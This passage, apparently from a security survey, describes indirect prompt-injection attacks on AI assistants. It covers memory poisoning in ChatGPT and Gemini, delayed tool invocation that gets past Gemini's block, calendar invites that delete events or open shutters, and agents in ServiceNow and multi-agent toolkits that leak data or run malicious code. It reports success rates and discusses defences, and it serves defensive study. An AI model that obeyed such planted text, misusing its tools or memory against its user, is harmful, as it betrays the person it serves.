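Together, the experiments make it plausible that people often fail to notice when an assistant is compromised. They do not establish Nassi and colleagues' comparison with email, because a low detection rate for assistants is not evidence of a higher rate for email. Testing the comparison would require giving one group a false message from an assistant and another group the same words in an email.

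### Unrequested summaries and public listings

Nassi and colleagues warned of two further variants they had not tested. One would remove even the half-click by targeting products that run a language model on each message as it arrives, as Apple Intelligence does to summarise notifications. Receiving the hostile text would then be enough to set off the attack. A summariser without tools could give the user a false summary, while an assistant that could also send mail or open links might do far more. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini came close to this variant, since any app that could raise a notification could deliver the text, but the user still had to ask Gemini to read the notifications.

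The other variant, which Nassi and colleagues call a "digital mine", would not target a chosen victim. An attacker could put hostile text in a public place, such as YouTube or, in their hypothetical example, the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps, and wait for someone's assistant to fetch it. The attacker would not need an email address, and calendar settings would offer no protection, but the restaurant listing would have to appear when people asked for somewhere to eat. Greshake and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that the underlying method worked against a real product, when they used text on an ordinary web page to steer Bing Chat.

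## Poisoning the assistant's permanent memory

Unlike a poisoned conversation, a poisoned entry in permanent memory can affect later conversations unrelated to the original email or document. The attacker doesn't have to send anything else.

### How permanent memory works

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. The product built around it keeps a store of notes and later copies some of them back into the context. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two equations. During a conversation, a writing mechanism W examines the user's input U, which includes any attached document, and adds entries to the store M:

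M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later conversation with new input U′, a retrieval mechanism R selects entries from the enlarged store, and the model G uses them to produce its reply y:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

A hostile document can influence the first step because it is part of U. By the second step the document is gone, and its only trace is whatever W saved.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four triggers for a write to memory. The simplest is an explicit instruction, such as a request to remember that the user is vegetarian. Many assistants also have a standing developer instruction to save anything that seems useful. The third is compaction, in which the product summarises a conversation that has grown too long or has ended, and keeps the summary. Finally, some assistants save a task they have just completed as a reusable procedure.

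With the first trigger, an attacker has to get the model to follow a command. With the others, the model decides what to keep, so the hostile text may not need to contain a command. For instance, a claim that appears several times is more likely to survive compaction because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance.

Products also differ in which component writes memory entries. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model that responds to the user calls a memory tool. Other systems use a separate memory manager, a program that processes the conversation and selects what to keep. The entries may appear as a list of short facts on a settings page or be kept in a text file in the assistant's working folder.

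Assistants return the entries to the context in different ways. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT loads all of them. Other products load only the entries closest in meaning to the user's question, or use a second model to pick the relevant ones. OpenClaw, an assistant that can carry out tasks on a computer, retrieves entries only when the model itself starts a search of its memory.

### Two kinds of persistence

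These differences complicate Brodt and colleagues' distinction between retrieval-dependent persistence, where the hostile text sits in a mailbox or calendar, and retrieval-independent persistence, where it sits in the assistant's own memory. They write that the first gives an attacker a chance of reactivation, while the second "guarantees it".

The assistant is guaranteed to see a planted entry only if the product loads every memory entry into every conversation. If the product selects entries instead, the attack also depends on the planted entry being retrieved. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model choose the entries, it picked a planted preference or belief for only 3% to 8% of unrelated questions. Even when the assistant sees a planted entry, it may not act on it.

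Memory still has advantages over a mailbox for the attacker. The memory entry remains after the user deletes the original email, and the assistant later reads it as a fact about the user or a user preference, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. Even so, of the 36 published cases that Brodt and colleagues tabulate, nine relied on ordinary storage (retrieval-dependent persistence) and only six on memory (retrieval-independent persistence).

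### The early attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free accounts and its main paid plans that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May, Johann Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue, not a security one. On his blog, Embrace The Red, Rehberger showed in *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* that a planted entry could make ChatGPT stop working in one conversation after another until the user deleted it by hand.

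Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that stole data from users of the ChatGPT macOS app. It began when a user had ChatGPT read a hostile page or document. Its text made ChatGPT save an instruction to memory that applied to all future conversations. From then on, ChatGPT loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server with each reply and put the conversation's text in the image's web address, so the server's log recorded both sides of every new conversation.

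OpenAI had introduced a check on such addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The macOS app came out later without it. Rehberger sent OpenAI a full demonstration in June 2024, OpenAI fixed the app in September, and he made the attack public on 20 September. The fix stopped the app from sending data to the attacker's server, but a web page could still write to memory, and Rehberger advised users to check their stored entries regularly.

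By early October, Rehberger had used the remaining weakness to build a command-and-control channel. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes a stored entry that made ChatGPT visit a GitHub page at the start of each conversation and follow the instructions there. Rehberger could then change what ChatGPT did next by posting new instructions, without reaching the victim again. In his tests, these instructions changed the user's name in memory and made ChatGPT draw a picture of the user based on the false entries. He also found approved web addresses whose owners could read the incoming requests, which made data theft possible again.

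This attack required both a poisoned memory and web access. Brodt and colleagues point out that command and control needs an application that fetches untrusted material from the internet. Without web access, the poisoned assistant would keep repeating the original instruction.

Unlike ChatGPT, Gemini generally refused to use sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted material. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from February 2025, describes how Rehberger got round this. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions and asked for a summary. The summary ended by offering to tell him more, and it included a condition that an ordinary answer such as "yes" would trigger a write to memory. When he answered, Gemini treated the write as his own request. It saved that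 he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat, and later repeated the false age when he asked.

Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024 and the delayed-invocation technique behind it more than a year earlier. Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. That rating fits the demonstration, in which the victim had to upload a hostile document and continue the conversation, and a notice appeared on screen with each memory write. It fits the technique less well, because Nassi and colleagues used the same kind of delay with a calendar invitation that the victim never had to open. They suggest that a stored entry could make Gemini promote a particular investment in every future conversation.

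Both companies addressed data theft before the planted instructions. According to Techzine, Google limited earlier attacks of this type by restricting how Gemini displayed links, then took no further steps against delayed invocation because no known way to extract data remained. That approach works only until someone finds another way to extract data, as Rehberger did with ChatGPT.

In one part of Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it carry out the attacker's task before answering each question. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to make an attack persist and to steal private information from users' memories. SafeBreach's 2026 attack through phone notifications also wrote to Gemini's memory.

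### How often a planted entry changes behaviour

A demonstration needs to work only once, but to find out how often such attacks succeed, researchers have to measure separately whether the assistant saves the entry, whether the entry returns in a later conversation, and whether the model then acts on it.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models in May 2026. They paired 700 documents, including news articles, court rulings, emails and program code, with false memories an attacker might want to plant. In 500 cases, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or character. In the other 200, it was meant to affect actions, for example by having the assistant leave a safety clause out of every job offer. The user asked an ordinary question about the document, and the researchers checked what the assistant saved.

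They then tested 400 of the false memories in new conversations without the original document. Half of these conversations were on a related topic. The table gives the results for assistants that write their own memories. The "acted on" columns cover related topics only.

| Model | Preferences and beliefs: saved | Preferences and beliefs: acted on once loaded | Actions: saved | Actions: acted on once loaded |
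|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

The models that saved the most planted entries were not always the ones that acted on them most. GPT-5.5 stored almost every false preference, but only about half of them affected its answers, while Gemini stored fewer and used more. Claude was protected mainly because it rarely saved entries meant to change its actions. When such entries were already in its memory, it followed 60% of them.

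When the later conversation was on a related topic, the separate model selected the planted entry at least 90% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues found that, across all three stages combined, the attack achieved its aim in 41% to 74% of related conversations for preferences and beliefs, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% for actions. In unrelated conversations, it succeeded at most 1% of the time for preferences and beliefs and at most 5% for actions. A planted entry about cryptocurrency is therefore dangerous mainly when the user asks about a related topic, such as investments, rather than an unrelated one, such as a recipe.

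The method of retrieval can weaken this natural limit. In another test, the system always loaded a fixed number of entries, choosing those closest in meaning to the request from a store of 40 to 60. It retrieved planted entries about actions at least 98% of the time, even when the request was unrelated to the attacker's aim, because those entries resembled ordinary work instructions. For planted entries about preferences and beliefs, loading five entries instead of fifteen cut retrieval on unrelated requests from 34–44% to 3–6%.

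These results come from an optimised attack, in which one model proposed wordings and another criticised the failures. The researchers also reworded many of the false memories to resemble questions the user was likely to ask. A cruder attack, which hid the instruction in a fake customer review, succeeded less than 5% of the time against the two GPT models and never against Claude when the assistants wrote their own memories. But it worked on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek in most of the tests involving preferences and beliefs.

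The laboratory versions also differed from the real products. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed some of the companies' instructions from leaked or inferred text. The set-up affected the results, and GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when they gave it document formatting and memory rules modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

The researchers also tested attacks on live websites, but only ones that had already worked in the laboratory. These succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The test confirms that real products can save planted memories, but it cannot show how often a new attack would succeed. Claude's 96% here therefore does not contradict its much lower rates in the table.

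### Useful memory and safe memory

In a June 2026 study, Dash and colleagues compared two assistants that used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, but handled memory differently. OpenClaw saves sparingly and searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. Hermes saves more freely, compacts its memory sooner, and copies its stored memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session. The researchers ran 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack and tasks such as reading email, browsing the web and running code.

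Hermes saved the attacker's instruction in 67% of cases on average, and OpenClaw in 34%. When the instruction was in memory, it influenced a later session 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives a combined rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw, a much larger relative gap than for saving alone.

A high write rate can also be misleading within a single product. Instructions designed to trigger on an ordinary reply from the user entered OpenClaw's memory most often, at 68%, but only 14% of those entries later had any effect. Plain commands entered memory 18% of the time, and 44% of those entries had an effect. Overall, the two methods had an effect in 9% and 8% of attempts.

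The assistants differed most on attacks that contained no command. In one example, a document about office networks mentions a fraudulent web address as the normal place to re-enter a Wi-Fi password. This looks like the kind of useful fact that an assistant would save. Hermes saved such false facts in 65% of cases and OpenClaw in 8%.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make memory useful also make it easier to poison. An assistant that saves more and recalls it automatically spares its user repetition, but it also gives a planted entry more chances to be saved and recalled. The reasoning is sound, but the experiment supports only the claim about poisoning, because the researchers measured how vulnerable each assistant was and not how much more useful Hermes's memory made it. They also compared only two products, which differed in several respects at once, so the results do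 not show how much of the difference in vulnerability comes from saving freely and how much from automatic recall. This matters to developers, who might be able to restrict one and keep most of the benefit of the other.

The study also tested four existing detectors of prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the memory attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless material. It found 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable signs, such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. A filter that looks for suspicious wording has little to detect when a false statement is worded normally. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks did not help.

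### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory involves marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts intended to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries such as health, finance and law.

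The companies placed the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The button offered a summary of an article, but the request also included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or, in the most aggressive cases, to store whole passages of advertising. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that let website owners add the buttons with almost no technical work. The tools' makers advertised them as a way to get a site cited in AI answers, much as makers of earlier tools promised higher search rankings.

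Microsoft counted attempts, and its figures do not show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. The company says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. But Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial claims were among the easiest false memories to plant, so at least some of these attempts probably succeeded.

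The method also differs from the attacks on Gemini and ChatGPT in that the hostile text is in the link and reaches the assistant as the user's own message, not as part of a document it reads. A rule against saving anything from outside material might therefore not stop it.

### Defences and what they cost

Rehberger's main recommendation to OpenAI and Google was to ask the user before saving anything to memory. This would expose many planted entries, including those from marketing links, because the user would see the proposed text before it took effect. In early 2025, Gemini instead notified users as it saved an entry, so anyone who missed the notice had to find the entry later. Brodt and colleagues rate the inconvenience of confirmation as moderate and warn that people make mistakes when approving requests. Someone who sees several requests a day may stop reading them, and an entry such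 as "prefers Brand X" does not look dangerous. Confirmation also makes a memory that works in the background somewhat less convenient.

Another approach is to block writes to memory once the assistant has read outside material. Gemini's early rule did something like this, but it failed because the block had lifted by the time the user replied. Rehberger therefore proposed keeping the restriction for as long as untrusted text remains in the context and requiring the user's approval for every sensitive action. That would stop the delayed attack if users judged the approval requests correctly, but it would also affect much normal work, since an assistant that handles email and documents has outside text in its context most of the time.

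A milder defense is to instruct the model not to save anything from documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several such instructions, and the results varied widely. A simple warning barely helped GPT-5.4, which still saved 97% of the false preferences and beliefs. An automatically refined warning cut that to zero and kept Kimi to 6%, but Kimi's rate rose to 65% when the researchers adapted the attack to it. Combining a simple warning with markers around the untrusted text kept four of the six models below 4%, even against the adapted attack, but DeepSeek still saved more than half.

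Users appeared to lose little, because the models still saved things when users asked them to directly. A request to remember the dates in an attached letter is harder to handle, because the user wants the assistant to save something a stranger wrote.

A record of where each entry came from would help with that case. Dash and colleagues propose that assistants keep such a record and either give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or set them aside. The user could then see that a supposed preference came from a web page. This would interrupt people less than constant requests for approval, but developers would have to preserve the sources when a conversation is summarised, and current summaries usually mix them together. A marketing link could still produce an entry marked as the user's own unless the product also recorded that a link had supplied the words. Neither of the 2026 studies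 tested this defence.

Users can review what their assistant has stored. Microsoft advises them to delete entries they do not recognise and to consider clearing the memory after clicking a doubtful link, and Embrace The Red notes that ChatGPT offers temporary chats that do not use memory. Reviewing memory only takes some time, but the damage may have begun by then, and the user has to notice a plausible sentence in a long list. The models gave users little help with this in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, although Claude often told the user about a planted instruction it had refused. GPT-5.5 and Kimi sometimes recognised one in their private reasoning but did not mention it to the user.

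Clearing everything is more reliable because the user doesn't have to identify the bad entry, but it also deletes genuine preferences. Brodt and colleagues rate frequent resetting as a heavy burden on usability for this reason. A reset also doesn't remove the original source. If the hostile document is still in the user's files, the assistant can read it again and save the same entry.

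## Misusing the assistant's tools and calling its other agents

An attacker who wants to cause harm only once doesn't need to poison the assistant's permanent memory. While a poisoned conversation lasts, the hostile text can trigger the assistant's tools, starting with those of the agent that read it. Gemini's Calendar agent was open to this kind of misuse because it could delete events as well as list them.

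### Deleting a calendar event

In one demonstration, Nassi and colleagues sent a calendar invitation whose title contained an instruction to delete a random upcoming event. They then asked Gemini's web application to read the week's events. The hostile title entered the context along with the genuine ones, and Gemini used its deletion tool to remove an appointment. The instruction exempted the hostile invitation, which stayed on the calendar and could presumably trigger another deletion later.

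The paper is unclear about when Gemini deleted the event. The text describes one continuous sequence following the request, but the screenshots show the deletion after the user thanked Gemini, which fits the title's instruction to wait for a further message. If the screenshots show the correct order, the orchestrator called the Calendar agent twice, once for the user and once for the attacker. That would explain why the summary table describes the method as automatic agent invocation.

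The researchers also used this method to add events, which can send someone to a meeting that does not exist. They rate the harm as minor because a user can easily reschedule a deleted meeting, but this assumes that the user notices the deletion before missing the meeting. Most attackers would gain more from deleting a particular meeting than a random one, but the researchers do not report trying this.

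The user had asked only to see the events, which requires a single tool that reads the calendar. But the request brought in an agent that could also delete them. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn against approving a broad tool or account before work begins, when nobody yet knows which actions will follow. They argue that a system should check each action against the user's task when the assistant attempts it, so a request to read the calendar would not justify a deletion.

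### Gemini's two safeguards

The Calendar agent had no tool for opening a window, so a hostile title had to bring in the Google Home agent to open one. Google meant to prevent this kind of chain by letting only the orchestrator start an agent and by keeping each agent's context private.

The attack broke neither rule. The hostile title reached the orchestrator in the Calendar agent's output, and the orchestrator then called the Home agent itself. The diagram shows which permissions the attack could exploit at each step.

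```
Hostile event title
   |
   v
Calendar agent: list, create, change and delete events
   |
   |  the agent's output, including the title
   v
Orchestrator: call any available agent
   |
   +--> Calendar agent: the same calendar actions
   +--> Gmail agent: read mail
   +--> Google Home agent: operate lights, locks, heating
   +--> Utilities agent (Android): open websites and apps
```

Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two records, one of who has passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of information came from. A sound decision about an action needs both. Gemini's rules controlled which component could call which, but they did not stop a stranger's invitation from causing the orchestrator to call the Home agent.

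Nassi and colleagues recommend context isolation as one mitigation for automatic agent invocation, although they report that Gemini already had it when their attack succeeded. It may still stop cruder attacks.

### Delayed invocation

Gemini also restricted when it would use certain tools. Johann Rehberger discovered this in November 2023, when the product was still called Bard, and described it in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. Hostile content could make the assistant call its flight, hotel and YouTube extensions immediately, but not the Workspace extension, which gave access to the user's email and documents. Google had blocked that extension during any turn (one user message and the assistant's response) in which the assistant read untrusted material.

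The block lasted only until the end of the turn. Rehberger sent an email containing an instruction that would apply to the user's next request. Gemini summarised the email without calling the Workspace extension. At the user's next request, it searched their files and copied a document into the chat. The immediate danger was limited because no known way remained to send the document to an attacker. But Embrace The Red warned that the impact would be high if Google added extensions that could change things, and by early 2025 Gemini's agents could edit a calendar and control smart-home devices.

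The calendar attacks used the same delay. When the user asks about upcoming events, the planted instruction enters the conversation along with the answer. It tells the assistant to act once the user does something they will probably do, such as saying "thanks". When the user later says it, the orchestrator processes the new message together with the earlier conversation, finds the condition met, and calls the Home agent. Nassi and colleagues used this method to switch on lights and a boiler and to open windows.

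Delay can also defeat a stricter design, in which the assistant plans every step from the user's request before reading any outside material. The assistant then reads a hostile event title too late for it to add a step to that plan. But as Brodt and colleagues point out, the title can still leave a conditional instruction in the orchestrator's context that takes effect later. When the user sends another message, the orchestrator makes a new plan with the hostile text already in its context. To prevent this, the design would also have to keep untrusted text out of later planning.

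Waiting for a second message can make the attack fail, because a user who checks the schedule and closes the app never sends one. The delay also helps hide the cause, since a user who sees the lights come on after saying "thanks" has little reason to suspect a calendar invitation. Google later blocked delayed invocation, and in November 2025 it confirmed that it had also dealt with a newer variant SafeBreach reported in August.

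### The confused deputy

Rehberger called the Gemini weakness a confused deputy problem. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems designer Norm Hardy. It tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

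The compiler had the right to change that file even though the user did not. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user and the administrators, with no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular file.

The sender of an invitation has no right to delete the victim's appointments, but Gemini does, and it uses that right for the sender. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection can do as much damage as the attacker could with direct access to the tools. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are especially prone to misusing their authority in this way because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

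The comparison is weaker on the question of whose permissions the assistant exceeds. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a confused deputy attack as one in which a logged-in user gets an agent to reach something that the user may not. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of someone or something and a resource it may use. Then the attack requires

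(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

An example is an employee who asks a company's assistant for everyone's salary, when the assistant can open the personnel database and the employee cannot. Indirect prompt injection has different conditions:

source ∉ S and H(action) = 0

Here S is the set of authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user, and H is 1 if the action serves the user's task and 0 if it does not. Both conditions must hold, because people sometimes want an assistant to follow a stranger's instructions. For example, someone who asks it to follow a recipe from a website wants it to follow the recipe's instruction about oven temperature.

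The two definitions describe problems that need different fixes. Limiting the assistant to its user's permissions would protect the salaries but not the window, because the user is allowed to open it. David C and Rehberger's looser usage still makes sense if the sender of the invitation counts as the person making the request, but developers should not assume from it that the usual fix of limiting permissions will be enough.

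*Silent Egress* (2026) identifies another difference from the traditional problem, in which it is unclear whom the deputy is serving. With a language model, the user's intent is unclear because the model cannot reliably distinguish a request to open a web page from instructions on that page. When the request is broad, such as "deal with my inbox", a checking program has little to compare an action against.

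Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing a name. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have passed one on. An assistant asked about the week's events could receive a capability to read those events and nothing more. The hostile title could still affect the answer, but it could not make the assistant delete an appointment or open a window.

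Capabilities help less when the task itself requires a dangerous permission. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that such limits can stop an agent from expanding its own authority or sending data to an outside destination its grant does not cover. It also proves that they cannot prevent a leak through a destination that the task allows and an outsider can observe, unless something also checks the content or quantity of what the agent sends. Similarly, a user who asks the assistant to clear out old calendar appointments must let it delete events, and a hostile event title might then influence which ones it deletes. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues found no framework that applied capabilities all the way from the user to the final tool.

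### The same weakness in other products

ServiceNow sells companies software for managing support tickets and other internal work. By default, the agents in its assistant, Now Assist, could find one another and share tasks. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested this with an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He put hostile text in a ticket's description. When an administrator had an agent categorise the ticket, that agent called a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user an administrator's role and sent data out by email.

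The case became public in November 2025. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that what the agents did was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow agreed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Customers therefore had to reduce the risk through their own settings, for example by requiring human supervision of powerful tools or putting agents with different jobs in separate teams. AppOmni has an interest in the problem because it sells a product that monitors these agents, but ServiceNow's confirmation supports its account of how they behave.

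The usual fix for a confused deputy is to run it with the permissions of the person who started the task. Now Assist's agents normally ran this way, but in this attack an administrator had started the task, so the attacker's text took effect with an administrator's permissions.

Brodt and colleagues list a related attack from August 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Text in a GitHub issue led the browser to steal data from the user's Gmail account and send phishing messages. They do not record a fix.

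These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured attack success rates for AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source toolkits for building systems of cooperating agents. Agents in these systems report errors and progress, and the system uses those reports to help decide which agent to call next. The researchers wrote hostile content that looked like one of these reports. An agent that read it passed it on as its own output, and the system then called another agent to run the attacker's code.

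A malicious web page got the systems to run malicious code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models, and in every attempt against some combinations of model and orchestrator. Earlier forms of indirect prompt injection almost never did so against the same systems. These rates do not transfer directly to Gemini or Now Assist, because the researchers tested toolkits close to their default settings, without a vendor's additional protections. But the results suggest that the weakness comes from orchestrators trusting their agents' output, a design that many products share.

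The tests also showed that one agent's refusal may not protect the whole system. In one AutoGen run, the agent responsible for writing code refused to write a malicious program. The agent that had been reading files then wrote one, with a comment warning that it was dangerous and should not be run, and a third agent ran it.

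## Control of home devices

A calendar invitation that reaches the Google Home agent can operate devices in the user's home. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated this by starting a boiler, switching lights and opening what they call windows. The demonstration took place in a new apartment in Tel Aviv, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025).

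All three attacks used the Gemini mobile app and delayed invocation. Gemini first answered the user's question about upcoming meetings, and operated the device only after the user thanked it.

The evidence consists of videos of the attacks, which the researchers recorded on their own accounts and devices, sent to Google and published. The videos show that a stranger's text could control real devices in early 2025, but not how reliably. The paper does not give the number of attempts, and a video would look the same whether an attack worked every time or only on the tenth try.

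The written record is weakest for the lights. A listing in the paper's appendix is captioned as the title that turned them on, but its text repeats the command to open the window. The project website of Nassi and colleagues has the same mistake, so the video is the only evidence. The lights come on in the paper's description of the experiment but go out in the accounts on the website and in Wired. Both may have happened, since the paper's summary table lists "on/off".

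In its reply to the study, which the paper prints in full, Google calls the scenarios "theoretical", although videos show the attacks. Google also thanks the researchers for helping to "spot and shut down" the problem.

### Windows or shutters

The paper refers throughout to opening windows, but Wired describes smart shutters rolling up over the four windows of the living room and kitchen. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, mentions raised blinds in *Smart home hacked using Gemini AI* (2025). The planted command used the word "window", so the researchers may have given their shutters that name in the Google Home app.

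A raised shutter lets people outside see in and removes one barrier to burglars, but they still have to get past the glass. Nassi and colleagues argue that burglars could enter through the opened windows. That would be true if the windows themselves were motorised, but it follows less directly when only the shutters are.

The difference may also explain why nothing stopped the command. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a page of rules for companies that make connected devices, requires a PIN before the assistant opens a door, garage, gate or window, but does not list shutters, blinds or curtains. These rules are from the April 2026 version and may differ from those in force during the study, but Google had made a similar distinction earlier. When the Gemini app gained home controls in November 2024, Google's notice excluded some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors,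 but allowed window coverings. Willison (2024) concluded that Google had considered prompt injection "at least a bit".

The paper states that the Home agent could control locks, although Google had already restricted what the agent could do with them. Nassi and colleagues mention that a burglar might want to unlock a door, but they did not demonstrate this.

### Why similar commands do unequal harm

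The titles for the boiler and the window are almost the same apart from the device name and the action. The harm depends on what the device does and on who is there to notice.

Turning on a boiler is worse than turning on the lights mainly because a boiler is easier to overlook. Anyone in the room can see the lights change and flick a switch, but a boiler gives less sign that it is running. Nassi and colleagues point out that people who are away might not discover either a running boiler or lights left on for hours or days, and they put the likely cost of each below $100.

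An opened window wastes little or no electricity, but it exposes the occupant to harm from other people, such as a burglar who climbs in or someone outside who takes photographs. Closing the window is as easy as switching the lights back, but it does not bring back stolen property or erase a photograph. The researchers propose that an assistant report each action it has taken and offer a button to reverse it, and they use the window as their example. The button would help a user who sees the notice within a minute or two, but it would do little for someone who reads it after a meeting.

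The attack also has a weakness as a tool for burglary, which the paper does not discuss. The command runs when the user happens to reply to Gemini, so the attacker cannot choose the time. The window and boiler titles contained nothing that would notify the sender if they worked, so a burglar would have to watch the building. A user who replies by phone might be at the office with the apartment empty, or at home and able to see the shutters open. A user who replies through a smart speaker is usually at home, because they have to be close enough to talk to it.

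Linked accounts increase the number of possible victims. According to Google, connecting Google Home gives Gemini access to every home and device that the user's account can control, including any that other people later share with the user. A malicious invitation sent to someone who helps manage a parent's heating could therefore affect the parent's house.

### What current assistants can operate

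As of April 2026, Google's help page for the Gemini phone app lists lights, outlets, thermostats, heaters, fans, blinds, shutters, televisions, washing machines and vacuum cleaners as devices the app can control. The app cannot complete actions on security devices that require a PIN, so it opens the Google Home app or gives the user a link to it. The table combines these limits with Google's rules for device makers and the results of the 2025 study.

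| Action | PIN under Google's rules | Gemini phone app | Demonstrated in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch lights on or off | Not required | Allowed | Yes |
| Turn on a heater or boiler | Not required | Heaters allowed | Yes, a boiler |
| Raise shutters or blinds | Not required | Allowed | Yes, according to Wired and INCIBE |
| Open a motorised window | Required | Refused | The paper says "windows" |
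| Open a garage door | Required | Refused | No |
| Unlock a door | Required | Refused | No |
| Disarm an alarm | Required | Refused | No |

The PIN is a strong safeguard because the device maker's system checks it, not the language model. When the assistant sends a command to unlock a door, that system requests a PIN and unlocks the door only if the PIN is correct. A stranger who writes a calendar title does not know the PIN, although a spouse or former flatmate might. Google's rules also allow a simple "are you sure?" prompt, but a distracted user can approve it without thinking, and Google does not recommend it for security devices.

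Companies introduced these limits to guard against human intruders. Google explained on an older help page that users could not unlock one model of lock by voice because an unauthorised person might speak the command. A rule that restricts an action regardless of who requests it works just as well against hostile text in an invitation.

The PIN restriction also inconveniences owners. A cyclist writing as ElPell complained in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* that they could no longer open the garage from a watch after Gemini replaced the previous assistant. The lock maker Nuki tells customers they cannot currently lock or unlock their doors by voice through Google Home, and blames the switch to Gemini and the PIN restriction.

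The PIN rule may not cover every device. In a forum thread titled *"Alexa, Open Overhead Garage Door" w/o PIN*, a user of Home Assistant, software for linking devices from different makers, reports that Google Home opened a garage door without requiring a PIN. One undated anecdote is weak evidence, but the report is plausible. Google requires the PIN check for products that makers want certified, and a connection that an owner sets up at home may not include it. Device categories are also a rough guide to danger. A smart outlet needs no PIN, whether it powers a lamp or an electric heater.

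Google tells users that home controls are "for convenience only" and that they should not rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop something could injure someone. The warning covers commands that fail, but not successful commands sent by someone other than the user.

The security of devices that need no PIN depends largely on the confirmations that Google added after the study. In its reply to the researchers, Google promises "explicit user approval for potentially risky operations", including some that involve device control. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) also reports new confirmations for controlling devices. Neither source specifies which home devices count as risky. Gemini would lose much of its appeal if it asked before every change to the lights, and Google has been working to make such commands faster. Release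 notes from Google (2026) advertise a saving of up to 1.5 seconds on commands to lights and plugs.

### Gemini on speakers and Alexa

Gemini for Home, the version for smart speakers and displays, combines the two features used in the 2025 attack: home controls and calendar events. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists both among its free features. Everyone in the household gets the new assistant as soon as one person switches, and the home cannot go back to the old one. An optional setting keeps the speaker listening for a few seconds after each answer, so it would hear a "thanks" said without "Hey Google". The calendar attacks relied on that kind of reply. The calendar titles used in those attacks may no longer work, because Google has since strengthened its defences.

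It is less clear how Gemini for Home handles locks. Google Nest Community announced at the launch of Gemini for Home that it supported all the same actions as Google Assistant, which could unlock some doors with a PIN. Nuki's notice suggests that it did not support all of those actions for Nuki's locks.

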